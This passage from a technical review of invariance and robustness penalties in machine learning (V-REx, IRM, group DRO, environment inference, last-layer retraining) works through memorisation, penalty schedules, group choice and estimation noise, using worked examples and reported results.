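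Whether the CoRe penalty still acts once a network fits its training data depends on whether it penalises the variance of the loss or of the logits. Suppose two pictures of the same person have logits of 10 and 20. Both losses are below 0.0001, so the variance of the loss is practically zero, but the variance of the logits is 25. The logit penalty therefore still has some effect at near-zero loss. However, a flexible enough network can give the same logit to every training picture with the same label, which makes this penalty zero too and leaves the logits of new pictures unconstrained.

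### When to raise the penalty

Krueger and colleagues report the problem on Colored MNIST in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They trained a network without the V-REx or IRM penalty in the loss and recorded both penalties. With enough training, both fell to very low values anyway because the network had memorised the training set.

Their remedy is to keep the penalty weight low for about 100 passes through the data, then raise it abruptly to its full value while lowering the learning rate in proportion. They call this a "waterfall" schedule, and the timing of the increase strongly affects test accuracy. A schedule that changed the weight exponentially did significantly worse, though still better than chance.

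Krueger and colleagues suggest that successful training has two stages. The network first learns features that predict the label, and the penalty then selects the stable ones. A penalty applied too early blocks further learning by pushing the network towards a constant prediction, which has the same risk in every domain. If the penalty comes too late, the risks and their gradients are already too small to separate colour from shape.

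Two measurements support this account. After a few passes through the training data, the network reached 85% accuracy in training and 15% on the reversed colours, as a network that follows colour would. Its accuracy on greyscale digits kept rising after that, so it was still learning about shape even though its predictions followed colour. The best moment for the jump came when training accuracy began to rise above accuracy on validation data with the same link between colour and label. Neither colour nor shape can predict more than 85% of the labels, so training accuracy above that is memorisation.

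The resulting rule, to raise the penalty when overfitting begins, needs no test data. But Krueger and colleagues found it by looking at the Colored MNIST runs it is meant to explain, and they left testing it on another task to future work. In their robot experiments, they chose when to raise the penalty by searching over 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps. The rule also doesn't specify how large β should be. The V-REx network on Colored MNIST finished its short run with 71.5% training accuracy, so it had not memorised its data, but it is unclear whether the penalty would prevent memorisation in a run ten times as long.

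### What the penalties do to small weights

In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang and colleagues analyse how penalties affect a feature that a model has barely begun to use. They borrow the method from Landau's theory of phase transitions in physics, which expands an energy in powers of a small quantity. Here the quantity is the feature's influence b on the prediction, in the same two-weight model as before. With squared error, and with the feature and label both scaled to ±1, the risk in environment e is

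R_e = ½ − c_e b + ½b²,

where c_e is the correlation between feature and label (in Colored MNIST, 0.6 and 0.8 for colour and 0.5 for shape).

For colour, the variance of the risks is 0.01b². Because b is a product of two weights, the penalty is fourth order in the weights, while the gain from learning colour is second order. If both weights are 0.01, ordinary training gives each a gradient of 0.007, and a V-REx penalty with β = 1,000 gives an opposing gradient of 0.00002. V-REx therefore can't stop a network from starting to learn colour, but it later limits how far the feature grows. With a penalty of strength 0.1 on large weights, colour's final influence is 0.6 without V-REx and about 0.03 with it.

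The IRM penalty, by contrast, depends on the size of the correlation as well as on its variation. In this model it is the average of (c_e b − b²)². For shape, the penalty is zero at b = 0 and at the best value, b = 0.5, but it is 0.0039 halfway between. With a weight of 1,000, this becomes a barrier of 3.9, while learning shape lowers the risk by only 0.125. A network that starts near b = 0 under a strong IRM penalty will therefore stay there, even though shape is perfectly stable. After a period of ordinary training, b is already past the barrier, which fits the waiting period well.

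With unlimited data, V-REx has no such barrier for shape. In a finite sample, however, a stable feature's correlations differ between environments by chance. If shape had correlations of 0.49 and 0.51, V-REx with β = 10,000 would cut shape's final influence from 0.4 to 0.13. Wang and colleagues found that the penalties damaged stable features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.

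The fourth-order rule doesn't hold when a constant prediction already has different risks in different environments. The V-REx penalty then contains a second-order term and acts from the start, but it can push the network in the wrong direction. If the environment with the higher starting risk also has the stronger colour link, learning colour brings the risks closer together, so the penalty speeds up that learning.

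Group DRO acts at second order because it changes the weights of the environments in the loss. In this example, it puts all the weight on the environment where colour's correlation is 0.6. This lowers colour's final influence only from 0.6 to 0.5, where it levels off.

The theory describes the point where training settles for models too small to memorise their data. It explains why a penalty might fail before the useful features have formed, but explaining the effects of memorisation requires a different argument.

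### A theorem on perfect fitting

An invariant predictor can exist, and can even fit the training data perfectly, while no method that insists on perfect fitting is able to find it. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove this for linear classifiers. In their setting, an input with label y (either +1 or −1, equally often) is

x = y·m_c + θ·y·m_s + noise.

The vectors m_c and m_s are the perpendicular directions of the core and spurious signals in d-dimensional space. The number θ gives the strength and sign of the spurious link. It is 1 in one training environment and takes another fixed value in the second. The robust error is the highest error rate over all θ between −1 and 1, so a good classifier has to ignore m_s. A classifier counts as fitting perfectly if every training example lies on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least γ, measured relative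 to the typical length of an input. Here γ can be any positive number, however small.

Take any two sample sizes above 65, adding up to N, any γ up to 1/(4√N) and any target error. If the second environment's θ is not too negative, there is a problem of this kind in which the following all hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

- A two-stage method, described below, finds a classifier whose robust error is below the target.
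- The average of y·x over the training examples is a classifier that fits perfectly.
- Any learning method whose classifier fits the data with margin γ has a robust error of at least 50%.

The last statement assumes that the directions m_c and m_s are random, since otherwise a method could guess them correctly. It covers methods that know which environment each example came from, so it still holds for methods that add a penalty on the risks. The vector m_c is an invariant classifier, and when the target error is small enough, it almost always fits the training data perfectly. But in so many dimensions, no method can reliably tell it apart from the other classifiers that fit equally well.

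The proof has two steps. First, the data contain no information about directions outside the span of the training inputs, so any part of the classifier that lies outside that span is a guess. In a high-dimensional space, such a guess is almost perpendicular to both m_c and m_s. The classifier is therefore, in effect, a weighted sum of the training examples, Σ a_i y_i x_i.

The second step uses the noise, which is nearly perpendicular across examples in many dimensions. An example's score therefore comes mostly from its own term in the sum, so fitting the example requires, roughly, that its weight a_i be positive. If the first environment has 800 examples and θ = 1, while the second has 100 examples and θ = 0, the classifier's reliance on the spurious signal is proportional to the sum of the first environment's 800 weights. Fitting the examples requires this sum to be positive, whereas invariance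 requires it to be zero.

When all 900 examples have equal weight and m_s is twice as long as m_c, the spurious part of the score is about 3.6 times the core part. If θ becomes −1, the spurious part pushes the score in the wrong direction and outweighs the core part, so the classifier does worse than chance.

The theorem proves that some problems are hard, not that all are. Its construction generally makes the core signal weaker than the spurious one, and it requires that the second environment not contradict the first too strongly. With 800 and 100 examples in the two environments, θ in the second must be above about −0.04, since a reversed link would let positive weights cancel the spurious signal. Colored MNIST meets that condition because colour agrees with the label in both training environments. Wald and colleagues expect a similar result for deep networks but don't prove one.

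### Applying the constraint to held-out data

Their remedy is to split each environment's data in half, learning features on the first half and imposing invariance on the second. On the first half, the method computes one classifier per environment, w_1 and w_2, by averaging y·x. On the second half, it combines them as v_1w_1 + v_2w_2, choosing the numbers v_1 and v_2 to maximise the average of the label times the score, provided that positive examples have the same average score in both environments. With only two numbers to adjust, the method cannot memorise hundreds of examples, so the constraint still has an effect.

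With unlimited data, the constraint becomes v_1θ_1 + v_2θ_2 = 0. If θ_1 = 1 and θ_2 = 0, the method uses only the classifier from the environment without the spurious link. If θ_1 = 0.8 and θ_2 = 0.6, then v_1 = −0.75 and v_2 = 1. The spurious signal cancels, but only a quarter of the core signal remains, along with the noise of both classifiers. When the environments are similar, the method therefore loses much of the core signal relative to the noise.

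Wald and colleagues tested the two-stage method in simulations with 800 and 100 examples, using the V-REx penalty in the second stage. They compared it with ordinary training and five other methods, including group DRO and the usual forms of V-REx and IRM. In low dimensions, the five methods had much better robust accuracy than ordinary training. As the number of dimensions grew, they all reached perfect training accuracy and their advantage faded. The two-stage method kept its robust accuracy and did not fit the training data perfectly.

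They also trained classifiers on random features of Waterbirds images, with a penalty on the difference in missed detections between land and water backgrounds. When the penalty acted on the whole classifier, it stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the same training images in this test, so this modest gain shows the benefit of having few parameters more than the benefit of held-out data.

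### Preventing the perfect fit

Perfect fitting also affects group DRO, because the worst group's loss is zero when every example's loss is zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with ordinary training and with group DRO on three tasks: Waterbirds, hair colour in CelebA photographs, and MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They then repeated the training with a much stronger penalty on large weights (1.0 on Waterbirds instead of the usual 0.0001), or stopped it after a few passes through the data. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

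| Task | Training | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
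| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under the usual settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group, and group DRO gained almost nothing on CelebA and MultiNLI. Once the network could no longer fit all the training data, ordinary training lost accuracy on the rare groups and group DRO did not. Preventing the perfect fit did not help, and could hurt, without an objective that protects the worst group. Group DRO with early stopping had 1 to 3 points lower average accuracy than ordinary training. A stronger weight penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, so the right kind of regularization depends on the network.

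Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO beat ordinary training by 17 points there even though both fitted the training set perfectly. Two networks with zero training loss can differ because the objective affects the path training takes before the loss reaches zero. V-REx could also have some effect during that period, and a penalty schedule tries to make use of it.

Even with a strong weight penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This adds 0.134C for a group of 56 pictures and 0.017C for a group of 3,498, so training focuses more on the smallest group, where a low training loss is least reliable.

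### Retraining only the last layer

A network may not need any penalty while it learns its features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way on Waterbirds. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had learned to recognise birds almost as well as a network trained on the plain images (95.5%), but their final layer gave the background too much weight.

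Deep feature reweighting keeps the features fixed and retrains the last layer on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common. Held-out data worked significantly better than reused training data, as expected from the argument about perfect fitting.

Retraining the last layer can recover a feature only if the network has already learned it. In one set of experiments, each image had an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, networks got every example wrong in the worst group, where the halves disagreed. Retraining the last layer recovered the harder feature when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well when it showed a car or a truck. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of training images, retraining recovered the harder feature in all three cases.

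Other researchers have questioned what the retraining achieves. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied why it helps even when the held-out set is as imbalanced as the training data. They expected held-out data to help by counteracting neural collapse, the tendency of a fully trained network to map all examples of a class to nearly the same point, but their evidence pointed to better group balance in the held-out set. Two recent methods that appear to do without balancing also turned out to balance the groups implicitly. On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that deep feature reweighting can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

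If last-layer retraining helps mainly because its data are balanced, it is more an alternative to V-REx than a way to make V-REx work. Balancing Colored MNIST would make colour uninformative and leave shape as the best predictor, but someone has to know that colour is the problem and label it, whereas V-REx needs only the environments. The two ideas could be combined by applying a V-REx penalty to the last layer on held-out data, but the layer could still fit those data perfectly. In a ResNet-50 it has 2,048 inputs, enough to fit a few hundred held-out images perfectly. The two-stage method avoids this by leaving only two numbers to learn.

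### Balancing the loss and the penalty automatically

In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) treat the choice of penalty weight and starting time as a problem with several objectives. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model improves one objective without worsening another. Minimizing a fixed weighted sum of the objectives cannot reach every such model, and getting good results this way often requires searching over many weights and starting times.

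Chen and colleagues' method, PAIR, uses three objectives: the average loss, the IRM penalty and the V-REx penalty. Each penalty can reject models that the other accepts. In one two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the label disagrees with shape 10% of the time in both environments, and with colour 11% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The practical IRM penalty accepts a model that uses colour and has a lower loss than the one that uses shape. V-REx rejects this model because its risk differs between the two environments. They prove that combining the two penalties recovers the invariant predictors in this family of examples.

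PAIR starts with a "descent" phase that minimises only the average loss. In the "balance" phase, it resets the weights of the three objectives at every step to bring them toward a fixed ratio, usually one at which the average loss equals 10¹⁰ times the IRM penalty and 10¹² times the V-REx penalty. Results on a modified Colored MNIST varied little with the ratio, and PAIR matched or beat an extensive search over fixed weights.

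On the original Colored MNIST, PAIR reached 69.2% and V-REx 68.6%, a difference within the noise. The gap was larger on WILDS, a benchmark of data with naturally occurring shifts, where PAIR had the best average rank of nine methods over six datasets, at 2.2, against 4.5 for ordinary training and 7.0 for V-REx. On online comments, worst-group accuracy was 56.0% with ordinary training, 64.9% with V-REx and 75.2% with PAIR. On images of cells, V-REx reached only 7.5%, against 28.8% for PAIR and 29.9% for ordinary training. Much of PAIR's advantage over V-REx thus comes from doing less damage to the model when the penalty doesn't help.

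Balancing the objectives does not help once a network fits its training data perfectly. A network with zero loss on every example has the lowest possible value of all three objectives, so it is Pareto optimal and there is nothing left to balance. If PAIR's descent phase ended after memorisation, the method would presumably fail as a late waterfall does. For very large networks, Chen and colleagues suggest freezing the features after the descent phase, which would make PAIR similar to the last-layer methods.

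### Testing the remedies on large networks

Pretraining probably changes when the penalty can work. A pretrained network has useful features before fine-tuning starts, so there may be no reason to delay the penalty, but the network may also memorise a small dataset within a few passes. The penalty would then work from the start of fine-tuning, but only for a short time. Neither the Colored MNIST experiments nor the theorem about linear classifiers establishes how long.

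A suitable experiment would take pretrained networks of several sizes and a dataset with a measured correlation shift, and continue training well past the point of perfect fit. It would compare these versions:

- ordinary training;
- V-REx with a constant weight from the first step;
- V-REx with a jump in the weight when the gap between training and validation accuracy opens;
- ordinary training, followed by retraining the last layer on held-out data with the V-REx penalty;
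- the same retraining on the same held-out data without the penalty.

Every version would use the same examples in total and set β by a rule fixed beforehand. The experiment would measure accuracy in an unseen environment and the variance of the risks on fresh data from the training environments. Scheduling suffices if the third version keeps its advantage as the networks grow and training continues. If its advantage fades once the training loss vanishes, the schedule only delays the problem. Held-out penalties suffice if the fourth version beats the fifth at every size. If those two tie, any improvement would come from the held-out data, not the penalty.

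## How groups are chosen and how well their variance can be measured

A variance penalty can act only on differences that appear within or between groups. V-REx needs the spurious relation to change between environments, and CoRe needs style to vary within an identity. Randomly splitting the Colored MNIST training images into two equal environments leaves colour agreeing with the label about 85% of the time in each. A classifier that uses only colour then has nearly the same risk in both, so V-REx has almost nothing to penalise. For CoRe, ten frames from one camera burst share their light, background and posture, so they reveal much less about whether a model relies on those features than two photographs of the same subject taken years apart.

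*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang and colleagues) gives formal conditions under which several environments identify the stable features. The relation between the chosen features and the label must differ between environments whenever a stable feature is left out or a spurious one is added. A spurious feature must also never compensate exactly for a missing stable one. Colored MNIST fails the condition on leaving out features, because a model that ignores both shape and colour is right half the time in every environment. V-REx rejects that model only because its average loss is high.

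### Splitting the data by a model's errors

Many datasets have no environment labels, so researchers have tried to infer them. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, prove that the split exposing a spurious feature most clearly puts the examples whose label agrees with the feature in one environment and the rest in another.

In Colored MNIST, this split makes the colour rule right on every picture in one environment and wrong on every picture in the other, which raises the variance of its risks from 0.0025 to 0.25. Shape is still wrong 25% of the time in both environments, because the label noise is independent of the colouring. V-REx would now favour shape even with β = 0, since it weights the two environments equally and the colour rule's average error is 0.5.

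Making the split requires knowing the spurious feature. The method that Creager and colleagues propose, EIIL, uses a reference model instead:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the frozen model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, with IRM or group DRO.

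If the reference model is very confident, step 2 can amount to putting the examples it gets right in one environment and those it gets wrong in the other. The table gives test accuracy. The last column shows IRM with the original environments for Colored MNIST, and group DRO with the true groups for the other two tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training | EIIL | Known environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
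| Colored MNIST, reversed colours | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Toxic online comments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

EIIL still needed some group labels. In the experiments on the comments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method on worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation data.

The method also assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the label noise in Colored MNIST. With less than 10% noise, shape predicts the label better than colour, so the reference model learns shape. EIIL then treats shape as the feature to avoid, so it failed where ordinary training did well. When they used a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference, EIIL did well at every noise level.

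On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference model that had not finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn easy features such as the background first. A network that fits its training data perfectly also has no errors left to split the data by.

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), from *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023), avoids that second problem by using held-out data. It trains two classifiers, each on a random half of the training set. When one confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, the other is trained to repeat the mistake, so both come to rely more on the spurious feature. XRM uses the number of repeated mistakes to choose settings, and the final mistakes to assign all training and validation examples to environments. The paper reports that other methods perform as well with these environments as with human labels, and that XRM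 takes about as much compute as one ordinary training run.

*ProME* (2026) argues against fixing the environments beforehand, because the split then reflects the reference network's features, which the final network may not share. It instead derives the split from a checkpoint of the network it then trains. It needs no group labels for the training data but uses them for validation.

### Two processes behind one dataset

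All of these methods have to guess which feature is spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that input-label pairs alone cannot settle the question. Their example has two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, independently of each other. Two processes produce exactly these data:

- **Shape is stable.** The label copies shape with 75% probability everywhere. Colour copies the label with 80% probability in one environment and 90% in the other.
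- **Colour is stable.** The label copies colour with 85% probability everywhere. Shape copies the label with 80% probability in one environment and 70% in the other.

When the environments are pooled in equal parts, the two datasets have the same distribution, so a learning method cannot distinguish them. But if the spurious feature later agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the right feature to use is shape under the first process and colour under the second. Environment labels resolve this ambiguity because the shape rule has a risk of 0.25 in both environments under the first process, but risks of 0.20 and 0.30 under the second.

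Lin and colleagues built both versions from coloured digits and measured accuracy after reversing the spurious feature.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeds on the usual task because it assumes that the feature a model relies on most under ordinary training is the spurious one. Lin and colleagues' theorem extends the example to general distributions that contain spurious features. XRM avoids the theorem's conclusion only by making a similar assumption, and would presumably also discard colour where colour is the stable feature.

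*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes the same argument for graph data, such as molecules. In its example, the parameter that sets the link to the label is 0.2 in both environments for the stable part of the graph, but 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other for the spurious part. In the pooled data both are 0.2, so the two parts cannot be told apart. In its experiments, two methods that infer environments did worse than ordinary training. Inference becomes possible if the spurious link is stronger than the stable one in every environment, or weaker in every one, but the data alone cannot confirm that this condition holds.

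### Side information

Lin and colleagues address this problem by using side information about each example, such as when or where it was recorded. Their method, ZIN, learns a rule that assigns examples to environments using only this information. ZIN trains the rule to create environments in which separately fitted classifiers would outperform the shared one by as much as possible, and trains the model to use features that leave no such gap.

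This works under two conditions, which Lin and colleagues prove are necessary and sufficient when the method selects among given features. First, once the stable features are known, the side information must not help predict the label any further. Second, each spurious feature's relationship with the label must differ between the groups in some split based on the side information. The date of a scan may meet both conditions, but a treatment that followed the diagnosis fails the first because it is an effect of the label.

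The first condition also explains why the split must not depend on the labels. A method that assigns examples one by one can put the pictures whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other, which makes shape look unstable. EIIL is such a method, and only its reference model determines which feature looks unstable.

In a simulation, a spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. With time as the side information, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, against 85.5% for IRM with the true split, 57.3% for ordinary training and 16.8% for EIIL. Lin and colleagues also tested heterogeneous risk minimisation, a method by Liu and colleagues. It alternates between inferring environments and learning stable features, so that each step can improve the other, and it relies on spurious features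 differing more between the inferred clusters than stable features do. It scored 50.0% here, no better than guessing. It did better at predicting house prices, with a worst-case squared error of 0.57, against 0.67 for ordinary training and 0.48 for ZIN with the year of construction as side information.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the side information. In a task of recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, where smiling was correlated with gender, ZIN's worst-group accuracy was 47.6% with one annotated attribute, the same as ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with the gender labels. On satellite data, location worked better than climate (66.1% against 62.5%). Lin and colleagues attribute this to climate helping to predict the land cover directly. Wang and colleagues have since used auxiliary variables in the same way in an optional version of their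 tail-reweighting method.

### Are the environments detectable?

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, propose testing a grouping before relying on it. Their system for industrial data includes a penalty on the variance of the loss between environments. They argue that this penalty has no effect unless an example's environment can be identified from the inputs.

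They measure this with mutual information, the average amount by which seeing an input reduces uncertainty about the environment. It is measured in nats and is zero if the input and environment are unrelated. With three equally common environments, it is about 1.10 nats if the environment can always be identified from the input. They require the most informative single input variable to have at least 0.05 nats of mutual information with the environment.

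| Dataset | Source of the environments | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Scania truck failures | clusters of a preliminary classifier's residuals | 0.396 |
| C-MAPSS simulated jet engines | recorded operating conditions | 0.501 |
| Gas sensors | chronological batches | 0.591 |
| MetroPT-3 sensor signals | clusters of the inputs | 0.626 |

All four pass easily. The highest score belongs to environments that the researchers made by clustering the inputs, which makes them detectable by construction. Colored MNIST would fail. Colour matches the shape class in 65% of the pictures in one training environment and 70% in the other, and the inputs are otherwise the same. The mutual information between input and environment is therefore about 0.0014 nats. Including the label raises it to only about 0.010, yet V-REx can learn to ignore colour from these environments.

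Cao and colleagues assume covariate shift, and their test suits that case. Under correlation shift, it can reject a useful grouping or accept a useless one, such as a split between two hospitals whose scans differ in brightness but have the same spurious relations.

### Noise in the measured variance

Even with ideal groups, training has to estimate the risks from a batch, a small random sample that the network processes at each step. Suppose a batch contains n examples from each of m environments. The average loss in environment e is then the true risk plus a random error with variance σ_e²/n, where σ_e² is the variance of individual losses in that environment. These errors make the averages differ even when the true risks are equal. The expected value of the measured variance is

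Var(R_1, …, R_m) + (1 − 1/m) · σ²/n,

where σ² is the average of the σ_e². The factor 1 − 1/m appears because the errors also move the overall average, which absorbs part of them.

In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments. The variances of its individual errors are therefore 0.16 and 0.09, which average to σ² = 0.125. With 32 pictures per environment, noise adds 0.125/64, or about 0.002, to the true variance of 0.0025 between environments. The shape rule's true variance is zero, but noise adds about 0.003 because a rule that is wrong 25% of the time has more variable errors.

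Small batches therefore favour colour. The last column of the table is for the earlier rules, which follow colour on some share of the pictures and shape on the rest. It gives the colour share that minimises the expected penalty. V-REx approaches this share as β grows without limit.

| Pictures per environment in a batch | Expected penalty, colour rule | Expected penalty, shape rule | Share of colour with the lowest penalty |
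|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0103 | 0.0117 | 91% |
| 16 | 0.0064 | 0.0059 | 37% |
| 32 | 0.0045 | 0.0029 | 17% |
| 64 | 0.0035 | 0.0015 | 8% |
| 256 | 0.0027 | 0.0004 | 2% |
| unlimited | 0.0025 | 0 | 0% |

With batches of 32 and the error rate as the loss, no value of β eliminates the reliance on colour. The best blend still follows colour on 17% of the pictures, and its error on the reversed colours is 0.36, compared with 0.25 for shape alone.

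The noise term is β(1 − 1/m)/n times the average variance of individual losses, so small-batch V-REx also penalises variation within environments. With the logistic loss, a model that always predicts 50% has the same loss on every example, so its noise term is zero, and small batches strengthen the incentive to learn this useless model.

Noise also disturbs single training steps. V-REx multiplies each environment's gradient by 1 + 2β(R_e − R̄), and *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) credits negative values of this weight with removing features that don't help in every environment. But a noisy batch can produce negative weights even when the true risks are equal. For the shape rule with β = 40 and 32 pictures per environment, a difference of one error between the two environments is enough to make one weight negative, and the error counts are equal in only about one batch in nine.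 A typical difference of three or four errors gives weights of roughly 5 and −3, and chance determines which environment gets the negative one.

The bias is easy to correct. One way is to estimate σ² from the same batch and subtract the noise term. With two environments, another way is to compute the gap between their risks in each of two independent batches, multiply the two gaps, and divide by 4. Neither correction removes the randomness of individual steps. Reducing it requires larger batches or a smaller β.

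### Small groups

The size of the whole dataset also limits precision. In Colored MNIST, the test risk is 8R_80 − 7R_90, so extrapolating to it magnifies errors in the two estimated risks about tenfold. For the shape rule, the extrapolated risk would have a standard error of 21 percentage points with 500 fresh pictures per environment, and about 3 points with 25,000.

Dividing a batch into more environments makes the variance measurement noisier. With N examples divided among m environments, the noise term is (m − 1)σ²/N, so it is seven times as large when the same 64 examples are split among eight environments instead of two. Cao and colleagues merge each environment below a minimum size into its nearest neighbour to keep the penalty stable. Merging also averages away differences between environments. If it combined the 80% and 90% environments of Colored MNIST, the variance would be zero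 and the penalty would no longer discourage the model from using colour.

CoRe's estimator has a milder problem. It divides by the number of pictures in the group, so for a group of k pictures the estimate averages only 1 − 1/k of the true variance, which is half for a pair and 90% for a group of ten. A larger λ makes up for this if all groups have the same size, but otherwise large groups count for more. In Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's model, though, a predictor that ignores style has zero variance in every group, so small groups weaken the penalty without favouring the wrong predictor.

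Having too few groups is a more serious problem because, as Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note, the conditional variance then cannot be estimated accurately. Training on random batches can make this worse, because the penalty needs both images of a pair in the same batch. With 50 pairs among 20,000 images, a random batch of 128 would contain a complete pair only about once in 500 batches, so the sampler has to place both images of a pair in the same batch.

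## When the penalty makes the better groups worse

Even when the variance is measured perfectly, it can shrink either because the worse group's risk falls or because the better group's risk rises. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, so whether the penalty helps depends on which change is easier to make during training.

### The gradient for two groups

For two groups, the V-REx penalty is (β/4)(R₁ − R₂)², and its gradient is (β/2)(R₁ − R₂)(∇R₁ − ∇R₂). Suppose group 1 has the lower risk, and let g = R₂ − R₁ be the gap. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the penalty adds (βg/2)(∇R₁ − ∇R₂) to each step. That lowers group 2's loss and climbs group 1's. Including the average risk, the total gradient is

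½(1 − βg)∇R₁ + ½(1 + βg)∇R₂.

The weight on the better group is zero at β = 1/g and negative for larger β. For two hospitals with risks of 0.10 and 0.15, it turns negative above β = 20.

Group 1 can improve even when its weight is negative, because the groups share one model and what helps group 2 often helps group 1 too. If the two gradients have the same length and a cosine similarity of s, a small step raises R₁ only when βg exceeds (1 + s)/(1 − s). This threshold is 1 for unrelated gradients (s = 0), 3 at s = 0.5 and 19 at s = 0.9.

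A strong penalty can also raise both groups' risks when their gradients point the same way and group 1's is longer, because group 1's risk rises faster and the gap closes. For example, suppose two sets of photographs have yes-or-no labels, all correct in one set and 25% wrong in the other. A model with a true error rate of a then has a measured risk of a on the clean set and 0.25 + 0.5a on the noisy one. These are equal only at a = 0.5, which is the error rate of random guessing. The table gives the model that minimizes the penalized objective for several values of β, with the error rate as the loss.

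| β | Risks if the model can tell the sets apart (clean, noisy) | Risks if it cannot (clean, noisy) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.125, 0.25 | 0, 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.225, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.425 |
| unlimited | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Starting at β = 1/g = 4, a model that can tell the sets apart gives wrong answers, but only on the clean set. A model that can't tell them apart loses accuracy only when β exceeds 12, but then it does so on both sets.

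### When a higher training risk is worth it

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al.) aims to make training risks both lower and more similar, and acknowledges that these aims can conflict. Colored MNIST is designed to create that conflict. Switching from colour to shape raises the error in both training environments, but the model no longer fails when the colours are reversed. Group DRO did not make this switch. Its network was 88.9% accurate on the training environments, 17 points above V-REx, but did far worse than chance on the reversed colours. CoRe similarly loses accuracy on familiar data.

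Nothing offsets the loss on the noisy photographs, because the model with a = 0 has the lowest risk whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong. When training risk rises, we should therefore ask whether the levelled model does better than the one it replaced in some plausible environment.

The training risks alone cannot show whether a classifier relies on colour or the labels are noisy. The colour rule has risks of 0.20 and 0.10. A perfect classifier has the same risks on two sets of photographs with 20% and 10% of the labels wrong, so V-REx gives both classifiers the same penalty. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish a poorly fitted model from noisy data, and that it can force equally bad predictions everywhere.

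An obvious fix is to subtract the unavoidable part of the risk in each environment. This gives the model's regret, which is its risk minus the lowest risk any model could reach there. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) proves that this subtraction also matters in worst-case training. When noise differs between environments, minimising the largest squared error can amount to learning the noisiest environment's relation and ignoring the rest, whereas regret does not depend on the noise.

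For the photographs, the perfect classifier has zero regret in both sets, so a penalty on the variance of the regrets would not penalise it. But on Colored MNIST, colour is the best available predictor in each training environment, so the colour rule also has zero regret in both, while shape has regrets of 0.05 and 0.15. The change that fixes the problem with the photographs would therefore make the penalty favour colour on Colored MNIST.

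### Equal risk as the goal

Researchers on fairness reached almost the same formula for a different purpose. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, call a predictor perfectly fair if every group, such as men and women, has the same average loss. Since exact equality is rarely achievable from a finite sample, they minimise the average risk plus λ times a measure of how far the group risks deviate from one another. For two equally common groups and the standard deviation, this is

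average risk + (λ/2)|R₁ − R₂|,

which is the RVP objective with λ as the multiplier. As Krueger and colleagues note, equal risk is the goal in fairness and only a method in their own work.

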